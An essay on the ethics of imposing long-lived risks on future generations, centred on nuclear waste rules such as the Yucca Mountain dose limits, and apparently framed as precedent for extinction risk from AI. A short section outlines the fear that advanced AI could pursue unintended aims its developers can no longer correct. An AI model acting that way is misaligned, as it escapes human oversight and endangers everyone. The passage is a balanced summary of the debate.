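# Precedents for imposing long-lived risks on later generations, and what they imply for extinction risk from AI

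## What does it mean to impose a risk on people not yet born?

A long-lived risk is a chance of harm that continues after those who created it have died. Nuclear waste, greenhouse gases and chemicals that resist breakdown all carry such a risk. The generation that makes the decision gets most of the immediate benefit, while part of the danger passes to later generations, meaning people not yet born at the time. Regulators, treaty negotiators, courts and philosophers have spent about half a century working out what could justify imposing such risks and what should limit them. Their reasoning now also applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers fear could lead to the death of all humans.

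### A parcel on a crowded bus

Richard and Val Routley illustrate the problem with a bus on a very long journey through a poor country in "Nuclear Energy and Obligations to the Future" (1978; also in Robin Attfield's collection *The Ethics of the Environment*, 2008). Passengers get on and off along the way, the drivers change many times, and the bus is nearly always overfull. Early in the journey, someone sends a package of highly toxic, explosive gas to a distant destination in a very thin container. The sender knows that the container will probably not last the journey, and that it will certainly fail if the bus breaks down in the heat, the bus hits a large pothole or a passenger meddles with the cargo, all of which has happened on earlier trips. If the gas escaped, it would probably kill some of the people on board and maim or sicken others.

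The consigner argues that the gas may never escape, and says he is an optimist. He adds that the bus may crash and kill everyone first, that the passengers may change to another bus, and that the driver and passengers are responsible for a smooth ride. If the gas does escape, the people aboard by then may be degenerates or may not care whether they live. His main plea is need. His firm makes the gas as a by-product and can't afford a better container, and if the firm fails, his employees will lose their jobs and the village will lose their spending. The Routleys answer that this may explain what he did but doesn't justify it, because people aren't generally entitled to solve a problem they created by shifting a risk to life onto others who had no part in creating it.

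The parcel stands for radioactive waste and the passengers for future people. The essay concludes that nuclear power is morally unacceptable if the standards that govern conduct among contemporaries also govern conduct towards future people. The Routleys estimated that fission products need to be isolated for about a thousand years, and heavier elements such as plutonium for half a million to a million. They thought the energy supply might last 150 years, even with breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run. On those figures, perhaps 30,000 generations would bear a risk so that five could have the energy.

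Some of the parable's force comes from details that a defender of nuclear power would dispute. The thin container makes a leak likely from the start, but engineers and regulators argue about whether real waste will probably leak. The Routleys' forecast of more than 2,000 reactors by the end of the century was also too high, since the world had fewer than 500. And they ask for a "rigorous guarantee of safety" over the whole storage period, which is more than anyone asks of a chemical works or an airline today, so the demand is hard to reconcile with their appeal to equal standards. These objections don't undermine the claim about principle, which is that if the consigner's excuses are bad, they are no better when the passengers board later.

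### When one person may put another at risk

The consigner's conduct looks so bad because it lacks everything that ordinarily makes it acceptable to endanger someone else, though it has proved hard to say exactly what that is. In 1974, the political philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a harm that would violate someone's rights also violates those rights. If it does, social life would be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) points out that nobody could drive a car in a town where anyone else lives. If it does not, there must be some probability below which a risk is allowed, and Nozick saw no principled way to set it. In a tradition where stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, there is no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur, so it is unclear where a minimum for uncertain harms would come from.

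Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Imposing Risks" (1986) gives an everyday example of the difficulty, in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death, though critics doubt that both can be true. In the reverse case, which philosophers call a pure risk imposition, someone imposes a grave risk that by luck harms nobody. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, observes that a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent such an act and that a court could rightly punish it, although it is puzzling which of the victim's rights it infringed. If imposing a risk can be wrong even when it harms nobody, later generations might have a complaint about a container that happened to hold, as well as about one that leaked.

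Adding up expected harm avoids these puzzles about rights but creates others. The rule is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and sum the results. Under it, we should expose one person to a 0.9 chance of death rather than a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each, because 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1. A 1 in 1,000 chance of one death is 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths is 0.0005, so under this rule it is a mistake to choose the first option to avoid the larger accident. Many people would disagree, since this kind of caution about disasters is common, and the disagreement matters a good deal when the worst outcome is everybody's death.

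In practice, whether a risk is permissible depends mainly on four things, all of which are harder to apply when the people at risk are unborn.

The plainest difference between imposing a risk on living people and on people not yet born is consent. A surgeon may take chances with a willing patient that nobody may take with a stranger. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, a Cato Institute paper on disputes over reactors, dams, pollutants and laboratories, raises the question of when a risk counts as imposed and when people have agreed to it or accepted it. Someone alive today who buys a cheap house below a dam has arguably accepted some risk, but an unborn person has neither accepted nor refused. We can ask what she would agree to, but the people answering for her benefit if the answer is yes. Requiring actual consent from everybody is too strict even among the living, since any one resident could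 then stop all the neighbours from driving.

The reply that later generations share in the benefit is less hopeless, because they inherit roads, medicines, knowledge and capital that cheap energy helped to build. The Routleys considered and rejected this reply. In their view, nuclear fission was a stopgap, and later generations would still have to switch to renewable energy, but in a more crowded world with fewer resources and more dependence on high consumption. That forecast could be wrong, but the comparison behind it is sound, because a benefit that fades in two centuries can't make up for a hazard that lasts a thousand centuries.

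*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the case for risky but useful activities. Compensation is difficult even among the living. Suppose a laboratory accident exposes a hospital visitor to radiation that slightly raises her chance of a lethal cancer. A court that awards damages at once will pay her a small sum for a small risk, while a court that waits until she falls ill will be trying to compensate a dying woman for the loss of her life. Unless some fund or government survives the whole interval, neither method works for later generations, because the victims are not yet born when the risk is imposed and the people who imposed it are dead when the harm occurs. People today can leave later generations richer in general, but that wealth will not reach the particular people harmed.

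The last condition is fair mutual exposure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal begins with a right not to be put at risk by others, which stronger considerations can override. Ordinarily, exchange overrides this right. A may drive and endanger B because B may drive and endanger A. For a complex society, Hansson extends this to exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, so that exposing a person to risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Such an exchange is impossible with people in the year 3000, because they cannot endanger anyone alive today and so cannot offer restraint in return for ours.

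Some philosophers have concluded that we owe nothing to people in the distant future. The Routleys trace this conclusion to theories that base obligation on a contract, mutual exchange, the power to claim one's rights, or sympathy. People who live centuries apart can have these relations only weakly, if at all. As a counterexample, the Routleys describe scientists who put a cobalt bomb into orbit solely to test a piece of technology, with the bomb set to go off several hundred years later and kill everyone on earth. If we owe those people nothing, we can object that the experiment is expensive or badly designed, but not that it kills them. Few readers will accept this, which suggests that contract and exchange are at most part of the basis for obligation.

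The counterexample does not defeat every sceptic. The article *Justice and Future Generations* starts from the assumption that we owe no obligations to future generations, and that talk of such obligations is metaphorical or elliptical. A writer who assumes this can still condemn the bomb, provided there is a duty that concerns later people without being owed to them, in the way that a promise to a dying friend may concern her children. The two positions often recommend the same conduct, but they differ over who has been wronged and so over who would be entitled to complain. (Whether a policy can wrong people who would never have existed without it, the non-identity problem, is a further difficulty.)

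### Six questions for comparing cases

The four conditions, together with what engineers and decision theorists have learned about uncertainty, yield six questions to put to any long-lived risk.

1. Who bears the risk? The consigner does not travel on the bus. People who share a danger with those they expose have a motive for care that he lacks, although sharing it does not give them anyone's consent.
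2. Who gains? A risk is easier to defend when the same people carry the danger and enjoy the benefit, and when the benefit is more than an escape from an inconvenient change.
3. How long does it last? The figure needs comparing with the life of the benefit and with the life of the institutions that are supposed to keep watch.
4. Can anyone undo it? A bus passenger who discovers the parcel can get off, or throw it out. The Routleys admit that people living with nuclear waste can't easily do either.
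5. Can anyone compensate the victims? This takes a surviving payer, an identifiable victim and a loss that money or goods can repair.
6. How well do the decision-makers know the probability? A long service record gives a usable failure rate for a familiar component. For a new type there may be only experts' estimates, which need continual revision.

Very small calculated probabilities deserve particular suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if the failures are independent, and a single fire or maintenance error could destroy all three.

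### What a precedent can carry over

An argument from precedent applies the reason that settled one case to another case. A difference between the cases counts against the argument only if it removes that reason. Suppose a town stops a tannery from draining its waste into the river because people downstream drink the water, and a dye works then asks to drain its waste there too. The dye works makes a different product and may be smaller and better liked, but the precedent still applies if people drink the water downstream from it. If nobody drinks from that part of the river, the precedent doesn't apply.

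An appeal to need is different because it leaves the reason for the ban in place. If the dye works is the town's only employer, the firm still has to show that something outweighs that reason. The Routleys separated these two kinds of reply. An opponent could deny that ordinary obligations reach the distant future at all, or could accept them and plead overriding circumstances, and they thought each reply needed its own answer. Differences between nuclear waste and the bus parable also need to be sorted by how they affect the argument. Unlike the bus passengers, people exposed to nuclear waste have no exit, which makes the consigner's position worse. If later generations gained as much from nuclear power as they risked, that would remove one reason against it, the lack of any share in the benefit, but their lack of consent would still count against it.

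A precedent must also have been a good decision, or at least one made for a good reason. The fact that governments once allowed a hazard does not show that they were right to allow it, and in some of the most instructive cases they later changed their minds.

### Extinction risk from AI

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The main fear is that systems better than people at planning, science and persuasion could pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer correct. Another is that people could use such systems to make weapons capable of killing everyone. Researchers who take the danger seriously argue that developers train these systems instead of writing out their aims, have no reliable way to check what aims result, and are under competitive pressure to move fast. Doubters reply that this argument depends on several unproven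 steps, that more capable systems would not necessarily seek control, and that killing every human would be extremely difficult. Some add that the subject distracts from harms AI already causes. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and individual estimates of the risk range from almost zero to above 50%. Many who are worried expect the relevant systems within years or decades, so the catastrophe could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, including those who build the systems.

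## How were limits set for nuclear waste over ten thousand and a million years?

The Routleys' parcel would probably leak before it arrived. Engineers who design nuclear waste repositories accept that these will leak too, though much later, so regulators have had to decide how much radiation may reach people and how long the limit should apply.

Most of the radioactivity in fuel that has just left a reactor disappears within days, as short-lived products of fission turn into stable elements. Other fission products take decades to decay. A small remainder, mostly plutonium and other heavy elements, lasts for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years. According to the Federal Register (1985), the US government's journal of new rules, American power reactors were producing about 2,000 tonnes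 of spent fuel a year, far less than the roughly 158 million tonnes of chemically hazardous waste.

Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas, shows how a repository would leak. The plan was to put the waste in metal packages in tunnels under the mountain, with titanium shields above them to keep off dripping water. A little rain seeps down through the rock. Over many thousands of years it would corrode the shields and packages, dissolve some of the waste and carry it to the groundwater below, which flows roughly south towards the farms and wells of Amargosa Valley. People there would drink the contaminated water and irrigate their crops with it. An earthquake, a volcanic eruption or a drilling crew could open a faster route. In its final rule for the site, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2008) said the size and timing of the highest dose would depend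 mainly on the failure of the packages.

### The 10,000-year limit

The EPA issued the first general US standard, 40 CFR 191, in 1985. Its main requirement limited how much radioactivity could escape over 10,000 years, while separate limits on individual doses and groundwater contamination applied for only 1,000 years. The EPA estimated that a compliant repository holding the waste from 100,000 tonnes of fuel would cause at most 1,000 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years, or one every ten years on average. That much fuel was 50 years' output at the production rate of the time, so the standard covered a period 200 times as long as the electricity generation that produced the waste. The agency warned that the death toll was a speculative calculation for comparing levels of risk, not a forecast.

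The EPA chose this ceiling partly because it thought engineers could meet it. Its studies suggested that deep repositories would perform very well, and it expected the limit to add little to the cost of the national programme. The agency also compared the waste with the uranium ore it came from, which releases radioactivity in the ground, and calculated that the repository would leave later generations at no greater risk than if nobody had mined the ore. Burying the waste can still shift risk from families who live above an ore body in one state to families who drink the water below a repository in another. Some people can therefore end up in more danger even if the total risk is unchanged, although the baseline is attractive because keeping the total the same seems to impose nothing on anyone.

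A federal court sent the disposal rules back to the EPA in 1987. Congress restored most of them in 1992 but exempted Yucca Mountain, by then the only site under study. The Department of Energy, which would build the repository, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would license it, had worried that parts of the standard might be impossible or impractical to meet there, according to the Congressional Research Service report *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008). Congress told the EPA to write separate standards for the mountain, "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences.

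The Academy's report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), found no scientific basis for limiting the standard to 10,000 years or any other period. Its committee reasoned that some of the largest doses might not occur for several hundred thousand years, and that the site's geology was stable enough to analyse for about a million years. It therefore recommended assessing the repository against the standard at the time of greatest risk within that period. The committee declined to say how much risk was acceptable, which it considered a question of public policy. It noted that a single limit for all generations would satisfy the principle that later people should face no greater risk than people would accept today, but it left the choice between this and another version of fairness to "social judgment".

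The EPA kept the 10,000-year cut-off anyway. Its 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain, 40 CFR 197, limited the dose to a highly exposed local resident to 15 millirem (mrem) a year, or 0.15 millisievert. The Department of Energy had to calculate and publish doses beyond 10,000 years, but no limit applied to them. The department had projected that releases would peak after about 400,000 years, long after the limit would lapse.

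Nevada and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year cut-off, along with the matching part of the NRC's own rule (NRC 2005). The court ruled on the narrow ground that Congress had ordered the EPA to follow the Academy's advice and the EPA had not done so. The judges did not hold that later generations have rights or consider whether 15 mrem was safe enough. They remarked that the case might have been very different if the EPA had started from the Academy's advice and then adjusted it for policy reasons. Some commenters on the next version of the rule saw this as a way to keep the 10,000-year limit, but the agency decided to regulate for a million years.

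### From 350 to 100 millirem

In August 2005, the EPA proposed to keep the limit at 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years and raise it to 350 mrem a year after that. The higher limit was the estimated difference between the natural radiation people receive in Colorado and the smaller amount they receive in Amargosa Valley, from rocks, cosmic rays and radon gas. A future resident of the valley who received 350 mrem a year from the repository would therefore be exposed to no more radiation in total than someone living in Colorado today.

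For the later period, the EPA also proposed to judge doses by the median, or middle result, instead of the mean, or average. Computer models of a repository produce many possible doses, and a few extreme results can raise the mean, while the median stays the same however high the worst results are.

Most commenters opposed the 350 mrem limit. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research objected in *EPA Proposed Rule on Repository for High-Level Radioactive Waste Would Seriously Undermine Public Health* (2005) that it was three and a half times the most that members of the public may receive from any human activity other than medicine. The comparison with Colorado was also difficult in practice, because about 90% of the valley's residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe, and there were several ways to convert radon readings into a dose. The EPA concluded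 that it had no agreed method. Its final rule of 2008 set limits of 15 mrem a year up to 10,000 years and 100 mrem a year from then to one million years, and used the mean dose as the test in both periods.

### What the doses mean in deaths

The EPA first estimated that a yearly dose of 15 mrem would cause about seven fatal cancers a year per million people exposed. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators assume, 100 mrem would cause 7 × 100 ÷ 15, or about 47. In 2008 the agency used a slightly higher rate of 5.75 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1,000 mrem. That gives 8.6 fatal cancers a year per million people at 15 mrem and 57.5 at 100 mrem. Multiplying these figures by 70 gives the approximate risk to someone who receives the dose every year of a 70-year life.

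| Dose each year | Fatal cancers per million people per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mrem | 8.6 | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 mrem | 57.5 | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| 350 mrem (proposed in 2005) | 201 | 1.4%, or 1 in 71 |

The campaign group NIRS reached almost the same result for the 2005 proposal, a fatal cancer for 1 person in 72. The EPA has usually regarded an added lifetime risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 as protective. The risk at the 100 mrem limit is about 40 times the top of that range. Seventy years at 15 mrem a year carries about six times the top of the range, so the near-term limit was not especially strict by the agency's usual standards.

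These risks are for a person who receives the maximum allowed dose, and most neighbours of the repository would receive far less. In 2008 the Department of Energy projected that the highest average dose would be only 2 mrem a year, which works out at about one fatal cancer a year per million people. The risk figures are also based on present cancer rates and treatment. Even if the figures are right, the deaths would be too rare to notice. In a town of 1,000 people who all received 100 mrem every year, there would be one extra death about every 17 years, while cancer from all causes would kill around two residents every year. Because harm this rare would go undetected, the lack of detected harm at such doses, which defenders of the looser limits often cite, doesn't show that the doses are safe.

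### Whether the two tiers treat generations equally

Under the equal protection principle, predicted harm to later people may not exceed what is permitted for people today. Whether the 2008 rule meets this standard depends on which of today's limits we compare it with. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most governments follow, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 100 mrem a year from all artificial sources together, excluding medical treatment, work and accidents. By that measure, someone living near Yucca Mountain in the year 300,000 would have the same protection as people have now. However, regulators often allow a single site only part of the 100 mrem, so that the total from several sites stays below it. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons work, must meet a limit of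 15 mrem a year for 10,000 years. The person near Yucca Mountain could lawfully receive nearly seven times as much from one repository as WIPP's neighbours can today.

The EPA replied that other artificial sources of radiation near the mountain were negligible, so the repository could use the whole allowance. It thought guessing at future sources would be pointless. Any estimate would be a guess, but the EPA's approach assumes that nobody will build another radioactive source nearby for a million years, and that assumption favors the repository.

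The EPA defended the higher limit mainly by citing uncertainty. To measure how uncertainty grows over time, its analysts built a simplified model of the site, removed the drip shields and let just enough packages fail to give a mean dose of 15 mrem at 10,000 years. They then ran the model forward to the peak dose without any further failures. The range containing the middle 90% of results grew about a hundredfold. The EPA argued that when results are so scattered, no one can reliably use a model to distinguish a repository that would give 15 mrem from one that would give somewhat more, and that it makes little sense to call the lower limit more protective.

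This is a good reason to accept weaker proof about the distant future, but a much less convincing one for allowing people a higher dose. A wide spread means that the true dose could be far above the average as well as far below it, and a looser limit resolves that uncertainty in the builder's favor. The French rule of 1991 separated the two issues by setting 25 mrem a year as a firm limit for at least 10,000 years and keeping the same number afterwards as a reference value, to be weighed with other evidence. The EPA's choice was therefore partly between a strict number that later regulators could waive and a lenient one that they could not. It rejected the French kind of approach because it believed that Congress had asked for a limit, and because a soft target could be exceeded "for unspecified reasons and by unspecified amounts".

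The EPA had some support from Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee. Testifying to the Senate in a personal capacity, he said that applying a limit of 15 mrem for a million years to the highly exposed resident in the EPA's rule risked "excessive conservatism", or piling one cautious assumption on another. His committee had preferred to calculate the risk to a less extreme group. He said a higher limit was one way to compensate, but took no position on how high it should be.

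In the end, the agency claimed only that the two limits offered "comparable, if not identical, protections". It said there was no consensus on what we owe later generations or for how long, and that the concept of geological disposal had always implied higher doses once the packages failed. It acknowledged that the repository might protect hundreds of generations without their knowledge and then present its greatest risk to people who knew just as little about it. It also asked that nobody treat the rule as a precedent for other regulation. (Even if we read the second limit as a form of discounting, a sevenfold difference over hundreds of thousands of years implies a far lower yearly rate than economists use for climate damage.)

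In *Mortgaging the Future* (2005), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that the 2005 version's different limits for different periods suggest we merit more protection than our descendants, although we get the profit from the power plants. IEER similarly objected, in its *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule* (2005), that later people would bear the risk without getting the electricity. Shrader-Frechette also rejected the appeal to natural radiation, which by her figures causes about 3% of fatal cancers, or 18,000 American deaths a year. If polluters could excuse any harm that was no worse than a natural one, she said, fairness, compensation and consent would no longer count. Her objection applies equally to the EPA's earlier comparison with unmined ore. It has less force against the 2008 limit, which the agency no longer derived from natural radiation,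 though it still cited the comparison in support.

Her criticism of the statistics is less successful. She imagined a town of 715 people in which one baby receives 10,000 mrem, which she treats as a fatal dose, and everyone else receives 1 mrem. The town would pass because the average is just under 15 mrem. Under a median test, it would pass even if 357 residents received fatal doses. But the EPA was averaging across many model runs, not across residents. Each run calculated the dose to one hypothetical person who was already among the most exposed, and the baby in her example would have to be that person.

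A modified version of her worry about the median is valid. Out of 1,001 model runs, 500 could end with lethal contamination and the median could still meet the limit. The EPA addressed this in 2008 by returning to the mean, which rises with the worst results. She would still have had grounds to object to the final rule, because it kept a higher limit for distant generations than for near ones.

### The objection that chemical wastes get far laxer rules

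The nuclear engineers Per Peterson, William Kastenberg and Michael Corradini argued in *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2006) that the EPA had been strict enough. They defended even the 350 mrem proposal by comparing it with the rules for other dangerous wastes. The longest period the EPA required for any of those was 10,000 years, for hazardous liquids injected into deep wells. A typical permit for a solid hazardous waste site lasted 30 years, and the operator's responsibility ended within a century. Federal law did not count coal and mining wastes as hazardous. Yet arsenic, lead and cadmium do not decay, so they are as poisonous after a million years as when they were buried.

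David Okrent and Leiming Xing of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied an approved disposal site for arsenic, chromium, nickel, cadmium and beryllium. They assumed that after 1,000 years people had forgotten the site and stopped monitoring it, and a farming community had settled there. They estimated the farmers' lifetime chance of cancer from the waste at 30%, about 75 times the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a radiation dose of 100 mrem a year.

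The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Okrent and Xing estimated all cancers among people living on the waste site, while the EPA's hypothetical resident lives outside a zone around the repository where no dose limit applies. A fairer comparison would put both groups at the same distance from the waste and count the same illnesses. Even then, the rules for the repository would probably still be stricter, since nobody has to show that the chemical site will be safe in 1,000 years, let alone a million.

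Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini thought policymakers should respond to this gap by turning to bigger risks and no longer questioning the nuclear standard. They pointed out that replacing the electricity from 63,000 tonnes of spent fuel would take about 5 billion tons of coal. Using that coal would leave 700 million tonnes of ash and sludge, release more than 650 tonnes of mercury, cause about 300 deaths among coal workers and damage the climate. This is a serious argument against a standard so strict that it drives a country back to coal. But it doesn't show that 350 mrem is acceptable in itself, and tightening the chemical rules would remove the inconsistency just as well. The three engineers partly conceded this when they wrote that the country would be safer if any very long-term standard applied to all long-lived hazards.

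Congress and the EPA applied million-year reasoning to one proposed nuclear waste site, after a lawsuit, while allowing permanently toxic waste to go into shallow ground on 30-year permits. This contrast weakens the case that the nuclear rules express a settled American view of what we owe to distant generations.

### How anyone can support a claim about a million years

No one can test a repository for a million years, so the Department of Energy had to rely on a performance assessment. Analysts first list the features, events and processes that might affect the waste, such as corrosion, earthquakes and a wetter climate, and estimate how likely each is. They then link these in a model of the sequence from water reaching a waste package to contaminated water reaching a well. Many quantities in the model are uncertain, so the analysts give each one a range of values, run the model many times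 with different combinations and look at the spread of doses. The mean dose has to fall below the limit. The NRC must then judge whether there is a "reasonable expectation" of safety, which involves examining the data and assumptions as well as the mean dose.

Estimating a dose requires assuming who receives it, and nobody knows who will live in Nevada in 300,000 years. The EPA therefore defined a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", who eats and drinks as people in Amargosa Valley do now and whose well draws on the most contaminated part of the groundwater. The Department of Energy had to assume that society, human biology and technology would stay as they were when it applied for a licence. This excludes hopeful possibilities, such as a cure for cancer, as well as some unpleasant ones, such as people settling much closer to the mountain. The resulting estimate is for a hypothetical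 person who lives as people do today, so it does not predict what will happen to anyone who actually lives there in the future.

Predictions about the geology are easier to defend, because rock changes slowly and leaves a record. The nearest potentially significant fault moves about 0.02 millimetres a year, or 20 centimetres in 10,000 years and 20 metres in a million. Clusters of small eruptions occurred around the site about 1 million and 4 million years ago. The Academy's committee examined this kind of history and judged that the site would probably behave in much the same way for another million years.

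Over a million years, however, small differences between estimates of yearly risk become large. Researchers' estimates of the chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository ranged from one in a million a year down to about five in ten billion. Both imply a small risk over 10,000 years. Over a million years, the higher estimate implies about a 63% chance of an eruption through the waste, and the lower one roughly a 1 in 1,850 chance. The rule also let the department ignore any event with less than one chance in 100 million a year, which can still amount to almost a 1% chance over the whole period.

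The engineered parts are even harder to predict, because estimates of how long the packages will last are extrapolated from laboratory tests. An earlier environmental statement, as the three engineers summarised it, put the peak risk at about 60,000 years, with worst-case doses similar to natural background radiation, which averages around 300 mrem in the United States. By 2008 the department projected a peak of 2 mrem. Better design may explain much of the fall, but the department cautioned that the number could change if someone successfully challenged its assumptions. Shrader-Frechette cited a 2001 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency that found uncertainties of 8 to 12 orders of magnitude in the projected doses, far more than the hundredfold growth in the EPA's experiment, which left out the greatest source of doubt by holding the number of failed packages fixed.

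Natural analogues, places where processes like those in a waste repository have already occurred, offer a check that doesn't depend on a model. The most famous is at Oklo in Gabon. Nearly two billion years ago, the uranium ore there was rich enough in fissile uranium to sustain chain reactions when groundwater seeped in, and these continued on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactions left fission products and plutonium like those in spent fuel, with no packages around them. Most of the plutonium stayed almost where it had formed until it decayed, although gases and some of the more soluble elements escaped.

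Oklo shows that rock can hold some of the most dangerous materials in nuclear waste for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about Yucca Mountain, because the Gabonese ore lay in conditions with little oxygen, where uranium barely dissolves, whereas the Nevada tunnels would be above the water table, where air can reach the waste. There is also a selection effect, because a natural reactor that leaked everything into a river would have left little for geologists to find.

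### Finland, Sweden and the American rules today

The Finnish and Swedish rules that the EPA consulted relied less on numerical estimates for the far future. Finland's 2001 guide limited doses to 10 mrem a year for as long as regulators could adequately predict how people would be exposed, and for at least several thousand years. After that, it limited the radioactivity that could leave the repository, so analysts did not have to guess about future diets and wells. Sweden's 1998 regulations capped the yearly risk of harm at one in a million for a representative member of the most exposed group. They required a quantitative analysis for the first 1,000 years and then an examination of various ways in which the repository and its surroundings might develop. Later guidelines extended the risk analysis for as long as it could help improve the repository, up to one million years.

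Both countries thus set stricter near-term limits than the United States but relied on them for less time. It is doubtful that the EPA's fixed limit for year 900,000 protects anyone better than the Swedish approach, although it looks firmer. The limit has force only when the NRC decides on a licence, and nobody will check the wells against it then unless institutions last far longer than any have so far. The Scandinavian approach gives more weight to the quality of the design, which the present generation can still control.

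The NRC has never decided a licence application under the million-year rule. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008, but the next administration abandoned the project, and the NRC suspended the licensing hearings in 2011. NRC staff later completed a safety review that found the design could meet the long-term dose limits, but they did not recommend permission to build. Both American standards appear to remain in force as of October 2026. In February 2026 the NRC dropped a 2007 proposal on guarding nuclear material at Yucca Mountain, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, but this did not change the dose limits.

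The American Nuclear Society, a professional body of engineers and scientists, has campaigned for several years to replace 40 CFR 191, which still covers every site except Yucca Mountain. It considers the rule adequate for WIPP but inconsistent with current international standards. Its final recommendations would make the dose to an individual the main test, as at Yucca Mountain, but still limit numerical evaluation to 10,000 years. The 2004 ruling does not prevent this, because the law that created the duty to follow the Academy's advice applies only to Yucca Mountain. Under either the present rule or the Society's replacement, a new American repository anywhere else would face no numerical dose limit after its first 10,000 years.

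## Should later generations inherit sealed waste or a continuing choice?

A dose limit sets how much radiation may reach people near a repository, but not what they should have to do, or be able to do, about the waste. One view is that the generation that made the waste should finish the job, so that nobody later has to guard it, repair it or pay for it. Another is that later people should be free to decide for themselves, so the waste should stay where they can inspect it and take it out. It is hard to do both, because the clay, concrete and rubble that let a repository work without guards also make the waste difficult to recover.

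### What governments have agreed

In 1989 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a safety standard for burying high-level nuclear waste. *Safety standards for high-level waste disposal* (1989), by the IAEA officials Linsley and Vovk, described it as the first international consensus on how to do this safely. One of the standard's two objectives was to isolate the waste "without relying on future generations to maintain the integrity of the disposal system". Under the standard, the people who benefit directly from nuclear power should carry the administrative, social and financial burden of disposal, and later people should not have to do anything to protect themselves. The future risk from a repository should also be no greater than would be acceptable today.

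Governments wrote similar ideas into treaty law in the *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997). Its objective, in Article 1(ii), is to protect people from radiation now and in the future while meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their needs and aspirations". Article 4(vi) sets out the equal protection principle, requiring states to "strive to avoid actions that impose reasonably predictable impacts on future generations" that are "greater than those permitted for the current generation". Article 4(vii) requires them to "aim to avoid imposing undue burdens on future generations", which means costs, work or restrictions that the generation that benefited should have borne.

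The words "strive" and "aim" oblige a government to try, but not to succeed. The articles give no dose figure, and each state decides for itself how much of a burden is undue. A government that has left its spent fuel in cooling ponds for 50 years can still claim to be striving. The main check is a series of review meetings where governments report to one another.

Neither clause of Article 4 gives later people a right to choose what happens to the waste. Supporters of keeping it accessible can appeal to Article 1(ii), since a later society might want to burn the leftover uranium and plutonium as fuel or treat the waste in a better way. The treaty's definitions also allow accessible disposal. "Disposal" means placing waste in a facility "without the intention of retrieval", while "storage" means holding it with that intention, so a repository that people could reopen still counts as disposal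 as long as nobody plans to reopen it.

### The case for sealing

The strongest reason to seal the waste is that no government or company has lasted nearly as long as the waste will. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever guards the waste has a 90% chance each century of handing the job on successfully. The chance of an unbroken guard is then about 35% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 38,000 over 10,000 years. Even at 99% a century, the chance of getting through 10,000 years without a lapse is only 37%. The EPA's 1985 standard allows for such lapses by not letting applicants count on guards, fences or maintenance for more than 100 years after disposal.

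People can forget a hazard much faster than that. In 1993 a contractor digging a trench in Spring Valley, a neighborhood of Washington, D.C., hit munitions that the US Army had buried there after testing chemical weapons during the First World War. Developers had since built houses on the site. At Love Canal in New York State, a written warning didn't stop the local school board from building a school on an old chemical dump. The deed mentioned the buried chemicals when Hooker Chemical sold the board the site in 1953. In 1978 the state began moving families out.

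Letting each generation leave the decision to the next may also be unfair. Each has the same reason to put off the expense, and the people who used the electricity may never pay for the disposal. This has already happened to some extent. According to Newswav's *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste*, which relied on a 2022 IAEA report, the world has produced almost 400,000 tons of spent fuel since the 1950s, and two-thirds of it is still in temporary storage. dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026) reported that Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 without having found a site for roughly 27,000 cubic metres of high-level waste. The waste sits in sixteen surface stores, and many of the Germans who will eventually have to deal with it never used the electricity.

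Finally, if descendants can easily reach the waste, so can thieves and armies. Theft also becomes easier with time, because the intense radiation that protects fresh spent fuel fades long before the plutonium decays.

### The case for rolling stewardship

Under rolling stewardship, each generation monitors the hazard and passes on to the next the duty, the means and the choice of what to do. Shrader-Frechette made an early case for something like this in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She argued that predictions about the Yucca Mountain site depended on disputable judgments, and that analysts had sometimes treated the failure to find a fatal flaw as evidence that the site was suitable. She therefore thought it was too early to bury the waste permanently, which would be hard to undo. She proposed monitored, retrievable storage for about a century, at sites where the local community had negotiated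 the terms and could hire its own experts.

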